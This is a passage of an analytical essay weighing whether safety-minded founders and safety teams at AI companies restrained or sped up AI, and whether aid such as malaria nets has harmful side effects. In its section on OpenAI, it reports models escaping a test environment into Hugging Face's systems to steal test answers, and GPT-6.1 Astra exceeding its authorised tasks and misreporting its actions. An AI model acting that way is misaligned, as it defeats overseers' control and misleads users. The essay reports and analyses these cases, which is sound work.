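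In January 2020 OpenAI researchers published *scaling laws*, formulas for how a model's performance improves with its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. When data and computing power are not the limiting factor, a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to N^−0.076, where N is its number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore has about 16% less error. With these formulas, a company could estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying to train it. Four of the ten researchers later co-founded Anthropic.

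GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that May, was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2. According to Hao, some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible and then delay the release, so that its lead would give researchers time to make the model safe. OpenAI instead began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of announcing it.

Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and others asked the board to remove Altman, which Anthropic has denied. They left OpenAI, and in 2021 about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, were among the first investors. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies later bought $500 million of non-voting shares.

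Tallinn has said that Anthropic would have raised as much money without him, perhaps on better terms, though safety-minded investors may have helped it recruit. He also spends the profits from his AI investments on safety. Wei Dai declined to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval of Anthropic's plans and partly because he feared becoming biased in its favour. If Tallinn is right about the money, his investment may have mattered more as a signal of approval than as funding.

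### The charge of moderate accelerationism

The strongest critical account is an essay by someone who had supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a training programme. The critic argues that Amodei's circle acted as "moderate accelerationists", who sincerely worried about AI but repeatedly chose to speed it up. First they scaled up GPT at OpenAI and published how they had done it, and then they founded a competitor. The critic thinks each step shortened the time to dangerous AI so much that no later safety work could make up for it, and guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years.

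The critic says the essay is not a balanced analysis. It leaves out the details of Anthropic's safety research because the critic gives them almost no weight, so it cannot show readers who value that research that the company's total effect was harmful. It also relies heavily on Hao's book. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of the essay's factual claims are wrong and that Hao is not a reliable source on the company, but did not go through the claims one by one. The employee has inside knowledge but also a reason to defend Anthropic.

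Part of the charge can be supported without inside information. Amodei's plan depended on OpenAI holding its models back, and OpenAI did not. The researchers also published their results, which showed competitors that larger models were worth the money.

### Would others have scaled up anyway?

Defenders of Amodei's circle say that somebody else would soon have built large language models, so the circle sped up their arrival by months rather than years. The main ideas were available outside OpenAI. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and in December of that year Baidu researchers reported that error fell predictably as training data grew.

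Other companies lacked the willingness to spend heavily on giant models. Hao reports that after GPT-3 came out, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, proposed combining the company's efforts to train one giant model, but could not persuade its leaders until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta made a similar request without success. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received $1 billion for such a project without a clear idea of what it was for.

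This evidence counts against the claim that the race was bound to begin when it did, but Hao's account makes other companies sound more passive than they were. Less than a year after GPT-3, Huawei announced a slightly larger model, with 200 billion parameters. Google announced one with 540 billion parameters in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. But both companies had seen GPT-3 first, so their models do not show what they would have done without it.

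A rough calculation shows how long the delay could have been. GPT-3 was about ten times as large as any earlier model of its kind. If training costs are proportional to size and halve every year, a company with the budget for the largest earlier model would have had to wait about 3.3 years to afford one as large as GPT-3. If its budget also doubled every year, the wait would have been about 1.7 years. A single ambitious manager could have cut it to a few months by spending more. A delay of either months or years is therefore plausible, depending mostly on how soon another company would have taken the same risk.

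Even a long delay might not have been good. Many people at OpenAI in its early days worried about a *hardware overhang*. If developers waited while chips improved, they could later scale up very suddenly, leaving society less time to adapt. Christiano thinks this effect was real, and probably larger than the benefit of the extra safety work a slower start would have allowed. The critic answers that the race also led chip companies to invest more, so developers now have more hardware than they would have had without it. Nobody has a good model of which effect is larger.

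### What safety-minded founders changed

Another defence is that safety-minded founders made the leading companies more careful than they would otherwise have been. If everyone who worried about AI had refused to work on it, the companies would have employed only people who worried less.

The founders did win some formal safeguards, but these often failed when they conflicted with other interests. DeepMind's ethics board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and four months later Musk helped launch OpenAI as a competitor. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023 because it no longer trusted him, but reinstated him within days under pressure from investors and employees.

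Anthropic is a better example of restraint. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. Anthropic says it began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. By waiting, it probably gave up an early lead in the market, but it did not prevent a race, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the spring of 2023, Anthropic was telling investors that it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the most powerful AI of the time.

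Early warnings about AI also helped to create the field that studies its risks. A journalist who attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 thought its preoccupation with AI was a mistake. The people he met there included Chris Olah, who helped to found mechanistic interpretability, and Buck Shlegeris, who later started the safety organisation Redwood Research. Eleven years later he wrote that he had been wrong and they had been right to take AI seriously. But being right about how fast AI would improve doesn't show that they made it safer, and Olah also co-founded Anthropic. The warnings drew people into both safety research and AI companies, so anyone who credits them with helping to create the field should also consider how far they led to the companies.

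Anthropic's success may also pay for more safety work. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which by one estimate could come to about $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Open Philanthropy has ever distributed. If the money comes, it will arrive years after the speed-up, when researchers may have less time to use it. Charities hoping for a share also have a reason not to criticise the company.

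### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

People have also moved from safety-funded work into companies that build AI. Open Philanthropy had been one of Epoch AI's main funders. In April 2025 three former members of Epoch AI founded Mechanize, which makes simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims eventually to automate all work. A prominent effective altruist called one of the founders a "sellout and traitor". Other effective altruists considered the insult unreasonable, and the founder thought the case for slowing AI down rested on questionable assumptions.

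Epoch AI studies trends in AI rather than ways to make it safe, and its staff never had to agree with their funders about the danger. Mechanize is one of several companies selling training environments, so AI agents might have improved almost as quickly without it. The case is therefore weak evidence of a large speed-up, but better evidence that funders cannot control how people later use the expertise and reputation they gained on a grant.

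### What the past implies for new work

Someone can believe that founding these companies did harm and still support new safety work. No one can undo Yudkowsky's introduction or unpublish the scaling laws paper. Several rich companies are now competing whether or not safety researchers help them, so a new test for dangerous capabilities cannot start the race, although it might still speed it up.

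OpenAI's founders did not trust Google to control DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders came to distrust OpenAI. Both times, people worried about AI supported a new company that promised to be more careful, and it became another competitor. A donor considering the next such company has good reason to expect the same result, but much less reason to expect it from an independent testing group or a campaign for regulation. Those could fail in other ways.

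Jobs at existing companies are harder to judge. One defender of Anthropic concedes that its leaders sped up AI significantly, but argues that hiring one more person who worries about AI speeds it up very little and may do a lot for safety. This can be true of each applicant, but if a thousand people accept the argument, the company gains a thousand skilled employees. Each has to weigh a small contribution to safety against an equally small share of the speed-up, and the balance will differ between someone who tests models for hidden goals and someone who makes them cheaper to train.

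## Does safety work restrain AI companies or lend them legitimacy?

Critics say that safety teams, tests and published frameworks make AI companies look responsible. As a result, they argue, officials regulate the companies less, worried recruits agree to join, and the public tolerates products it would otherwise oppose, so the companies can race with less resistance. Even if the researchers are sincere and their methods work, the critics think this freedom lets companies add more risk than the research removes.

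Suppose a company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and its safety staff cut this to 8%. If their work also leads a government to drop a law that would have cut the chance to 5% on its own, the staff have done harm overall, even though every method they developed worked.

If safety work mostly lends AI companies legitimacy without restraining them, bad test results would almost never change a release, companies would weaken their commitments when these became costly, and officials would be more lenient with companies that have safety programmes. If it restrains them, companies would sometimes give up revenue because of a test result and keep their promises under pressure, and their findings would make officials stricter. There is evidence for both views from 2025 and 2026.

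### OpenAI delays one model and cancels another

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

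In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of such concerns.

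OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned run on hold. The company said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored models use.

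The delay to Astra was short, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that it had lasted "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI first gave access to a small group that included the US government, and launched the model more widely that month. It had already begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its own hold, because the hold covered only one stage of training. The framework affected when and how OpenAI released Astra, but not whether it did.

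In late September, OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling the release it had planned for October. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests. One tested whether it stayed within the tasks it was authorised to do, and the other whether it told users what it had and had not done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that people had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. The cancellation shows that safety findings can change a release.

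OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel the release. Customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides what it did, and the company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale. It was under scrutiny too. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) lists other recent incidents in which the company's agents breached an Australian health statistics site and US government websites, and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

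Suppose someone is 50% confident that safety work restrains OpenAI. They think a cancellation like this has a 60% chance of happening if safety work does restrain the company and a 30% chance if it doesn't, since OpenAI might cancel for commercial reasons. The cancellation should raise their confidence to about 67%. It would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI cancelled a model that customers would have loved because of a danger they would never have noticed.

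### Commitments that depend on rivals

OpenAI loosened its safety framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Critics also objected to a new provision, quoted by Fortune (2025), under which OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

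A provision like this ties a company's standards to those of its least careful competitor. If every company adopted one, a single reckless release could free them all from their promises. But a company that holds back regardless of what its rivals do may let the most reckless of them take the lead.

In August 2026 OpenAI took the harder course and announced a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), the announcement came four days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI also said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023. Outsiders will not know whether the new version is stricter until a model reaches one of its limits.

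OpenAI reportedly broke an earlier promise altogether. In 2023 it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new "Superalignment" team, which was meant to build an AI system that could do alignment research. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that the team never received that share. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. This fits the pattern the critics predict, since the promise may have attracted recruits and good publicity for a year before anyone could tell that the company was not keeping it.

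### Officials and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement

The events of 2026 count against the charge that safety work reassures officials. In April Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the disclosure prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. Anthropic later had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both companies lost sales after disclosing what their models could do.

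In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

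The statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. One policy specialist who had talked to many signatories said they wanted only the option to pause later. Signing required very little of the companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. A critic could say the companies found a way to sound worried while leaving the difficult work to governments.

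But a company that wanted to reassure people would be unlikely to say that the world has no means of slowing AI down. The statement also gives politicians who favour regulation an answer to the objection that industry experts see no need for it. There is also a practical reason to involve governments, because companies that agreed among themselves to hold back could currently face antitrust claims, as Joe Benton, formerly of Anthropic's safety team, points out.

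OpenAI has been slower to say what it would accept. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, promised concrete proposals for pacing "soon". On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

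### Danger as advertising

Other critics think warnings are good for business. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors how powerful the model is. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because people might misuse it, then released it nine months later. By September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's valuation could reportedly approach $2 trillion and OpenAI's could exceed $1 trillion, so both had a lot to gain from seeming to own a uniquely powerful technology.

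This explanation fits some warnings better than others. A warning that a model can break into almost anything may attract a defence ministry or a bank that wants to find its own weaknesses. But OpenAI said roughly that GPT-6.1 Astra deceives its users and ignores its limits, which attracts nobody. The Hugging Face attack was a real intrusion, which the victim had already reported to the police. A warning can also be both sincere and profitable, so the fact that a company benefited from one does not show that the danger was invented.

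### The resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly". He said that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed that no rival would be as responsible, which locked them into a race to be first. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more worried.

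*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces Coxon's post, in which he says he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its general abilities. His departure therefore took nobody away from safety research. OpenAI, however, has lost several people who led its safety work, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to the news site Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI argue more generally that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because stronger models usually follow their users' intentions better. They concede that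 the consequences can be worse when a stronger model does not.

Resignations are weaker evidence than they appear that safety work gives companies cover. People leave when they think nobody listens to them, but also when they lose an argument at a company that sometimes listens. The threat of leaving may even restrain a company. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused in August.

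Mills reported for Axios that employees of AI companies had doubts about releasing their companies' strongest models. Their doubts partly support the defenders, since the companies have so far not released those models, but also support the critics, since the companies built them and still have them. Anthropic itself told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Bengio's case for leaving

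In October Yoshua Bengio asked employees who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He argues that safety efforts there sometimes conflict with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship, and that safety research has lost priority. Two weeks earlier, he had said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solutions.

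He rejects the two usual excuses for racing, that China must not get there first and that only one's own company can be trusted. He says that none of the companies and neither country is ready to build such systems safely. He also quotes Coxon, who describes colleagues as nearly resigned to the race and focused on making their own work as safe as they can. If that is accurate, safety work helps keep conscientious people at companies they might otherwise leave, as the critics claim.

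The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, nine days before Bengio's letter appeared, is some evidence against his argument. Somebody had to design the two tests, run them and persuade the company's leaders to act on the results. If everyone who cared about such tests had left, their replacements might have used easier ones. Bengio can answer that the company's next, stronger model was already in training, and that cancelling one release hardly slows a race.

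Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and tells his readers that it needs time and people like them. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. His advice therefore makes most sense for people who have a better place to work. Benton, for example, is joining METR to help show that independent checks on the companies are possible.

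### Karnofsky's case for staying

Holden Karnofsky argued the opposite in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, although he put anyone's odds of doing good in the long run at close to even. He thought that if everyone who considers AI very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because people who care less about the danger would take the investment and many of the jobs. He described three things a safety-minded company at the frontier can do.

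A safety-focused AI company can develop safety measures cheap enough that its rivals copy them. Both leading companies now give selected organisations access to their riskiest models first. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and OpenAI later did the same with Astra. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, but officials had also forced it to release GPT-5.6 in restricted tiers. OpenAI adopted expensive measures in August, but only after its models had attacked another company. This suggests that a serious accident can persuade a company to pay for safety when a rival's example has not.

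Safety work can also test rules that governments might later impose on everyone. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A regulator could make that a legal requirement. For now, OpenAI describes full *safety cases*, the detailed arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use, as a goal. Karnofsky's route ends in legislation, which he agrees is necessary for AI to become low-risk.

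Finally, a frontier company can gather evidence about what advanced AI does and publish it. Of the claims in this section, this one has the best support from the events of 2026, since Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos changed what the US government did. But outsiders mostly learn what the companies choose to tell them. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests, so that incident might have become public even if OpenAI had not disclosed it. Benton warns that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

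### Whether racing helps safety research

Companies also defend staying at the frontier by arguing that safety research depends on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out this argument before rejecting the race. Researchers need powerful models to study because results from weaker ones may not carry over, and powerful models may eventually do alignment research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

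Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that racing makes safety research less likely to succeed. Anyone trying to win has to trade some safety for speed, and has less opportunity to develop and deploy systems cautiously. If researchers need 12 months to understand each generation of models and a new one arrives every six months, they will always be studying outdated models. With 12 months between generations, they could finish studying each one before the next arrives.

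OpenAI's conduct in August supports this answer. It paused its largest run so its researchers could study smaller ones and gather more evidence of alignment before continuing. The researchers apparently needed time more than a stronger model at that point.

The two sides also disagree about what the racers want. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with two countries that each get 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Both would gain from a deal not to race if each could check that the other was keeping it. Karnofsky denies that AI companies are in this position, because he thinks too many of them do not believe in the danger and would keep racing even if everyone else offered to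 stop. Such a company might value the outcome where nobody races at only 1 point, less than the 2 it gets if both sides race, so it would refuse the deal.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement suggests that Karnofsky was too pessimistic about at least some rival companies, because their senior scientists asked for the means to slow down together. Those companies have not yet had to choose between a binding agreement and a lead over their competitors.

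### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how OpenAI or Anthropic would have behaved with no safety staff. Without them, OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra and left customers to discover its faults, or its product engineers might have noticed the faults and cancelled the model. OpenAI might also have found it harder to hire talented people and win officials' trust, and so have fallen behind. The safety staff probably deserve some credit for the cancellation and some blame for the company's ability to attract people and money, but public events are not enough to determine which effect was larger.

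Comparing companies does not isolate the effect of safety work, because those with the largest safety teams also tend to have the strongest models and the most public attention. Departures of safety staff are slightly better evidence. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after Heidecke had left, so the restraint did not depend on him alone, but he had been replaced and his team still existed.

Internal records would be better evidence than announcements. If OpenAI published every recommendation from its safety advisers, along with the expected cost of following it and what the company's leaders decided, outsiders could see how often the leaders followed expensive advice.

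## Global health: proven benefits and disputed side effects

Rohin Shah and Holden Karnofsky both used malaria nets as an example of good work with uncertain total effects. Nets have side effects that are hard to trace, but their intended effect is well established. Researchers can observe villages that have no nets, whereas nobody can observe how an AI company would have behaved without its safety staff.

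### What the trials found

Insecticide-treated nets hang over beds and kill or repel the mosquitoes that carry malaria. *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018) pools 23 randomised trials with more than 275,000 participants. It is a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. In 15 of the trials, researchers chose whole villages or larger areas at random to receive treated nets, sometimes by public lottery. The other places got untreated nets or none.

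Five trials compared child deaths from all causes in places with and without insecticide-treated bed nets. Each year, about 33 of every 1,000 children died without nets, compared with about 27 with them. The nets reduced deaths by 17%, saving 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 7.6). Because the researchers counted every death, this result already allows for some side effects. If the insecticide had poisoned children, or if children saved from malaria had soon died of something else, the difference would have been smaller.

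Most of the trials lasted between six months and two years, according to *Mass Distribution of Long-Lasting Insecticide-Treated Nets (LLINs)* (2021) by GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities. Many mosquitoes have since become resistant to the insecticide. Pryce and colleagues were unsure how much this mattered, but they did not lower their confidence in the result because of it.

Large campaigns also appear to reduce child deaths. Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility*, used surveys from 35 African countries to compare regions that received nets at different times and had different levels of malaria beforehand. They estimate that the campaigns cut the chance of dying before age five by 11.5%. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because other things may have changed in those regions at the same time.

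The main objections to nets are about effects that neither the trials nor the surveys measured, such as what happens decades later or what happens to fish and farm animals.

### Saved children and later births

An objection dating back to Thomas Malthus is that saving lives leaves more people to share the same resources. Saving children could also have the opposite effect, because fewer child deaths can lead to fewer births. Parents who want two children and lose one may have another, and parents who expect to lose children may have extra ones in advance. A mother whose baby dies also stops breastfeeding, so she can become pregnant again sooner.

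*The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (Roodman, 2014), a review for GiveWell, examines how saving lives affects birth rates. Between the early 1950s and the late 2000s, births per woman in developing countries fell from 6.1 to 2.7, while child deaths per woman fell by 1.6, or about two fewer births for each child death avoided. This ratio is a misleading measure of the effect of saving children, because women also got more schooling, higher incomes and better contraception, which would have reduced births anyway.

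Roodman put more trust in studies of how births change after deaths rise or fall. In 20 mostly rich countries over the twentieth century, a fall in the death rate led within a generation to a fall in the birth rate about 80% as large. In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, where families were larger, parents had 0.37 to 0.52 extra births for each newborn who died. An unfinished study in northern Ghana, where few couples limited the size of their families, found no effect.

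He concluded that the answer depends on how much couples plan their families. Where women have about two children each, saving a child prevents nearly one birth, so the population hardly changes. In countries such as Niger and Mali, saving 100 children prevents perhaps 33 to 50 births, which would add 50 to 67 people, at least in the short term.

Newer research complicates this. Wilde and colleagues found that net campaigns at first raised fertility by about 0.7 children per woman, although women used more contraception and said they wanted fewer children. The women were also healthier and more sexually active. The effect turned negative after one to three years, so they may have just had children earlier. Evidence from Europe fits Roodman's view of the long run. *A New Measure of Surviving Children that Sheds Light on Long-term Trends* (Malani and Jacob, 2024) found that the number of surviving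 children per woman there stayed remarkably steady while death rates and birth rates fell.

People with different values will draw opposite conclusions from these figures. If saving a child prevents a birth, that should reassure someone who fears overcrowding but disappoint someone who thinks creating a happy life is as good as saving one. On the second view, saving a life in Mali does a third to a half less good than it seems, and where parents replace nearly every lost child, almost the only benefit is the illness and grief avoided. People who think a living child has a stronger claim than a possible one will discount the benefit much less.

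Population growth could reverse the benefit only if the added people did others great harm. If saving two children adds one person, that person would have to do others as much harm as the two saved lives are worth. GiveWell points out that faster population growth need not lower living standards. Over centuries, the effects on technology and politics could be much larger, for better or worse, which is why Greaves uses nets as an example of complex cluelessness.

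### Money that governments stop spending

If a donor pays for bed nets, a finance minister may move health funds to something else. In 2010, Chunling Lu and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that each dollar of health aid to governments was associated with a fall of $0.43 to $1.14 in those governments' own health spending. Aid to nongovernmental groups was associated with a rise in government health spending.

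Other researchers disputed the data. Many countries had no reliable spending figures, and World Health Organization and International Monetary Fund figures often differed. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid found that the effect disappeared once they left out outliers and doubtful figures. Roodman also reanalysed the data and doubted the result. Even an accurate correlation would not show that aid causes governments to spend less, because donors may give more to governments that are spending less.

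The aid cuts of 2025 provided a rough test of whether aid had led governments to spend less of their own money on health. If it had, they should have spent more when the aid stopped. After the United States suspended much of its foreign aid, Nigeria's parliament added about $200 million to the health budget. American health aid to Nigeria was about $600 million in 2023, so the government replaced perhaps a third of the amount at risk. That suggests aid had displaced government spending only partly, if at all, but a poor country may be unable to raise money quickly even if aid had led it to spend less in the past. In December 2025 the United States began signing five-year agreements in which Kenya and other countries promised to spend more on health as American aid declined. These promises were made under pressure, so they are weak evidence that the money was available all along.

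Displacement is more likely to reduce the benefit of nets than to reverse it. Suppose a donor spends $100 on nets and the government cuts $43 from clinics that save a fifth as many lives per dollar. The cut cancels about 9% of the benefit. If the government cuts $114, it cancels about 23%. The government also spends the freed money elsewhere, perhaps on schools or soldiers. To reverse the benefit, it would have to cut programmes about as effective as the nets, or use the money to do serious harm.

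### Nets used for fishing

Some people fish with their bed nets. *Fishing with bed nets on Lake Tanganyika* (McLean, Byanaku and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 196 households in seven Tanzanian villages and found that 87% had done so. Nearly all had received their nets free. The most common reason for fishing with them was that people needed to earn money but could not afford a proper fishing net, which cost about $25.

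These villages were not typical. Koenker, Kilian and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to lost nets*, combined 14 surveys from Ghana, Senegal, Nigeria and Uganda, and found that households had used only 0.9% of their nets for anything but sleeping under. Three-quarters of those nets were already too torn to sleep under. The surveys also asked about older nets, but nets from the latest campaigns were at most 16 months old, so people may have put some of them to other uses later. Short, Gurung and colleagues (2018), in *The use of mosquito nets in fisheries*, collected reports of net fishing from 26 countries. These reports show that the practice is widespread, but not how many people do it.

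Mosquito nets used for fishing catch very young fish because the mesh is so fine. *The perverse fisheries consequences of mosquito net malaria prophylaxis in East Africa* (Jones and Unsworth, 2019) examined 25 catches from a bay in Mozambique and found that young fish made up 61% of the weight. Catching so many fish before they can breed could deplete the stock, though the study did not measure whether it had. Small fish also feed poor families, so fishing with the nets may do some good.

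GiveWell (2025) estimated the total effect of a campaign that reaches a million people. It compared a typical area with a "hot spot", where fish are already scarce and everyone who fishes uses the nets.

| | Typical area | Hot spot |
|---|---|---|
| Fishers who use the nets | 25% | 100% |
| Fall in fish stocks | about 2% | 35% |
| Child deaths from extra malnutrition | 1 | 72 |
| All harm from net fishing, as equivalent child deaths | 2 | 182 |
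| Benefit of the campaign, as equivalent child deaths prevented | 882 | 529 |

In a typical area, the harm would have to be hundreds of times larger to cancel the benefit. In a hot spot, the campaign loses about 60% of its value. About two-thirds of that loss comes from people spending less time sleeping under their nets, and the rest from damage to fishing. Many of the figures are guesses, and GiveWell thinks it is plausible that campaigns do more harm than good in some hot spots. It believes these areas receive fewer than 1 in 200 nets, but does not know how to identify them in advance.

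GiveWell decided to keep funding mosquito nets, partly because it felt wrong to give up a clear benefit to avoid harms that nobody has measured. Some of the people who bear those harms agree. *Widespread mosquito net fishing in the Barotse floodplain* (Larsen, Welsh and colleagues, 2018) reports that everyone interviewed in western Zambia said people regularly fished with the nets. Traditional leaders there blamed the practice for the decline in fish but insisted that net distribution must continue.

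### More people and more farmed animals

Some people who care about animals worry that saving people's lives or making them richer increases the demand for meat. They call this the *meat-eater problem*. The average person in China ate about 30 pounds (14 kg) of meat a year in the early 1980s and about 140 pounds (64 kg) by the 2010s, after decades of economic growth. Effective Altruism Concepts' *The meat eater problem* cites a highly uncertain estimate that an extra $1,000 a year for a fairly poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering.

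The result depends heavily on *moral weight*, meaning how much a day of a chicken's suffering counts compared with a day of good human life. Suppose all the meat is chicken, each bird provides 2 kg and lives six weeks, and every day of its life is bad. One person's meat for a year requires about 290 days of chicken suffering at China's earlier level of consumption and about 1,330 at the later one. The table compares this harm with the value of the person's year of life.

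| Moral weight of a chicken's day | Harm at 30 pounds of meat a year | Harm at 140 pounds of meat a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of a human's | 0.8% of the benefit | 4% |
| 1/10 | 8% | 36% |
| 1/3 | 26% | 121% |
| Equal | 79% | 364% |

With a moral weight of one-tenth, the problem reduces the benefit of saving a life at both levels of consumption, and with one-third, it reverses the benefit at the higher level. Pigs and cattle provide much more meat per animal, so counting them would reduce the harm, while counting farmed fish and shrimp could greatly increase it. If farmed animals have lives worth living, eating more of them might count as a benefit.

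The calculation also assumes that saving a person adds a meat eater. Where saving a child prevents another birth, the number of people eating meat hardly changes. In Niger or Mali the harm would be a half to two-thirds of the figures in the table. The people who receive nets also tend to eat little meat today. One estimate put the loss at about 9% of the value of GiveWell's recommended charities, even if animals suffered as much there as on farms in rich countries. But it didn't include the extra meat that the people saved may eat as they become richer.

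*GiveWell may have made 1 billion dollars of harmful grants* examines the problem for China, India and Nigeria, and suggests that GiveWell could offset the harm by funding the best animal welfare projects. A participant in the forum discussion *How do you deal with the meat eater problem* prefers to support projects that help people without increasing meat consumption, such as better access to contraception in Nigeria. They also think that global health donors harm animals much more by not giving the money to animal charities than through any effect on diets. This argument treats failing to help as comparable to causing harm, a view many people reject.

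Others refuse to count the animals against the child. They think a child's claim to be saved does not depend on what the child will later eat, just as a doctor should not ask about a patient's diet before treating an infection. They can still count the harm from net fishing, because the nets damage other people's food supply, whereas in the meat-eater problem the harm comes from a person's survival. Someone who judges actions only by their consequences will answer that the animals still suffer, but must then apply the same reasoning to hospitals in rich countries, whose patients eat far more meat than most people who sleep under donated nets.

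## Animal welfare: reforms that may harm other animals

Nobody can measure the full effect of a campaign to help hens the way researchers testing mosquito nets can count every child who dies, because the campaign may also affect fish, wild birds and insects. Researchers know little about how good or bad those animals' lives are, or how much a shrimp's pain matters compared with a hen's. Charities that save people face the same difficulty because of the meat-eater problem, but it is more awkward for animal charities, which may harm the kind of beings they exist to help.

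### Eating chicken instead of beef

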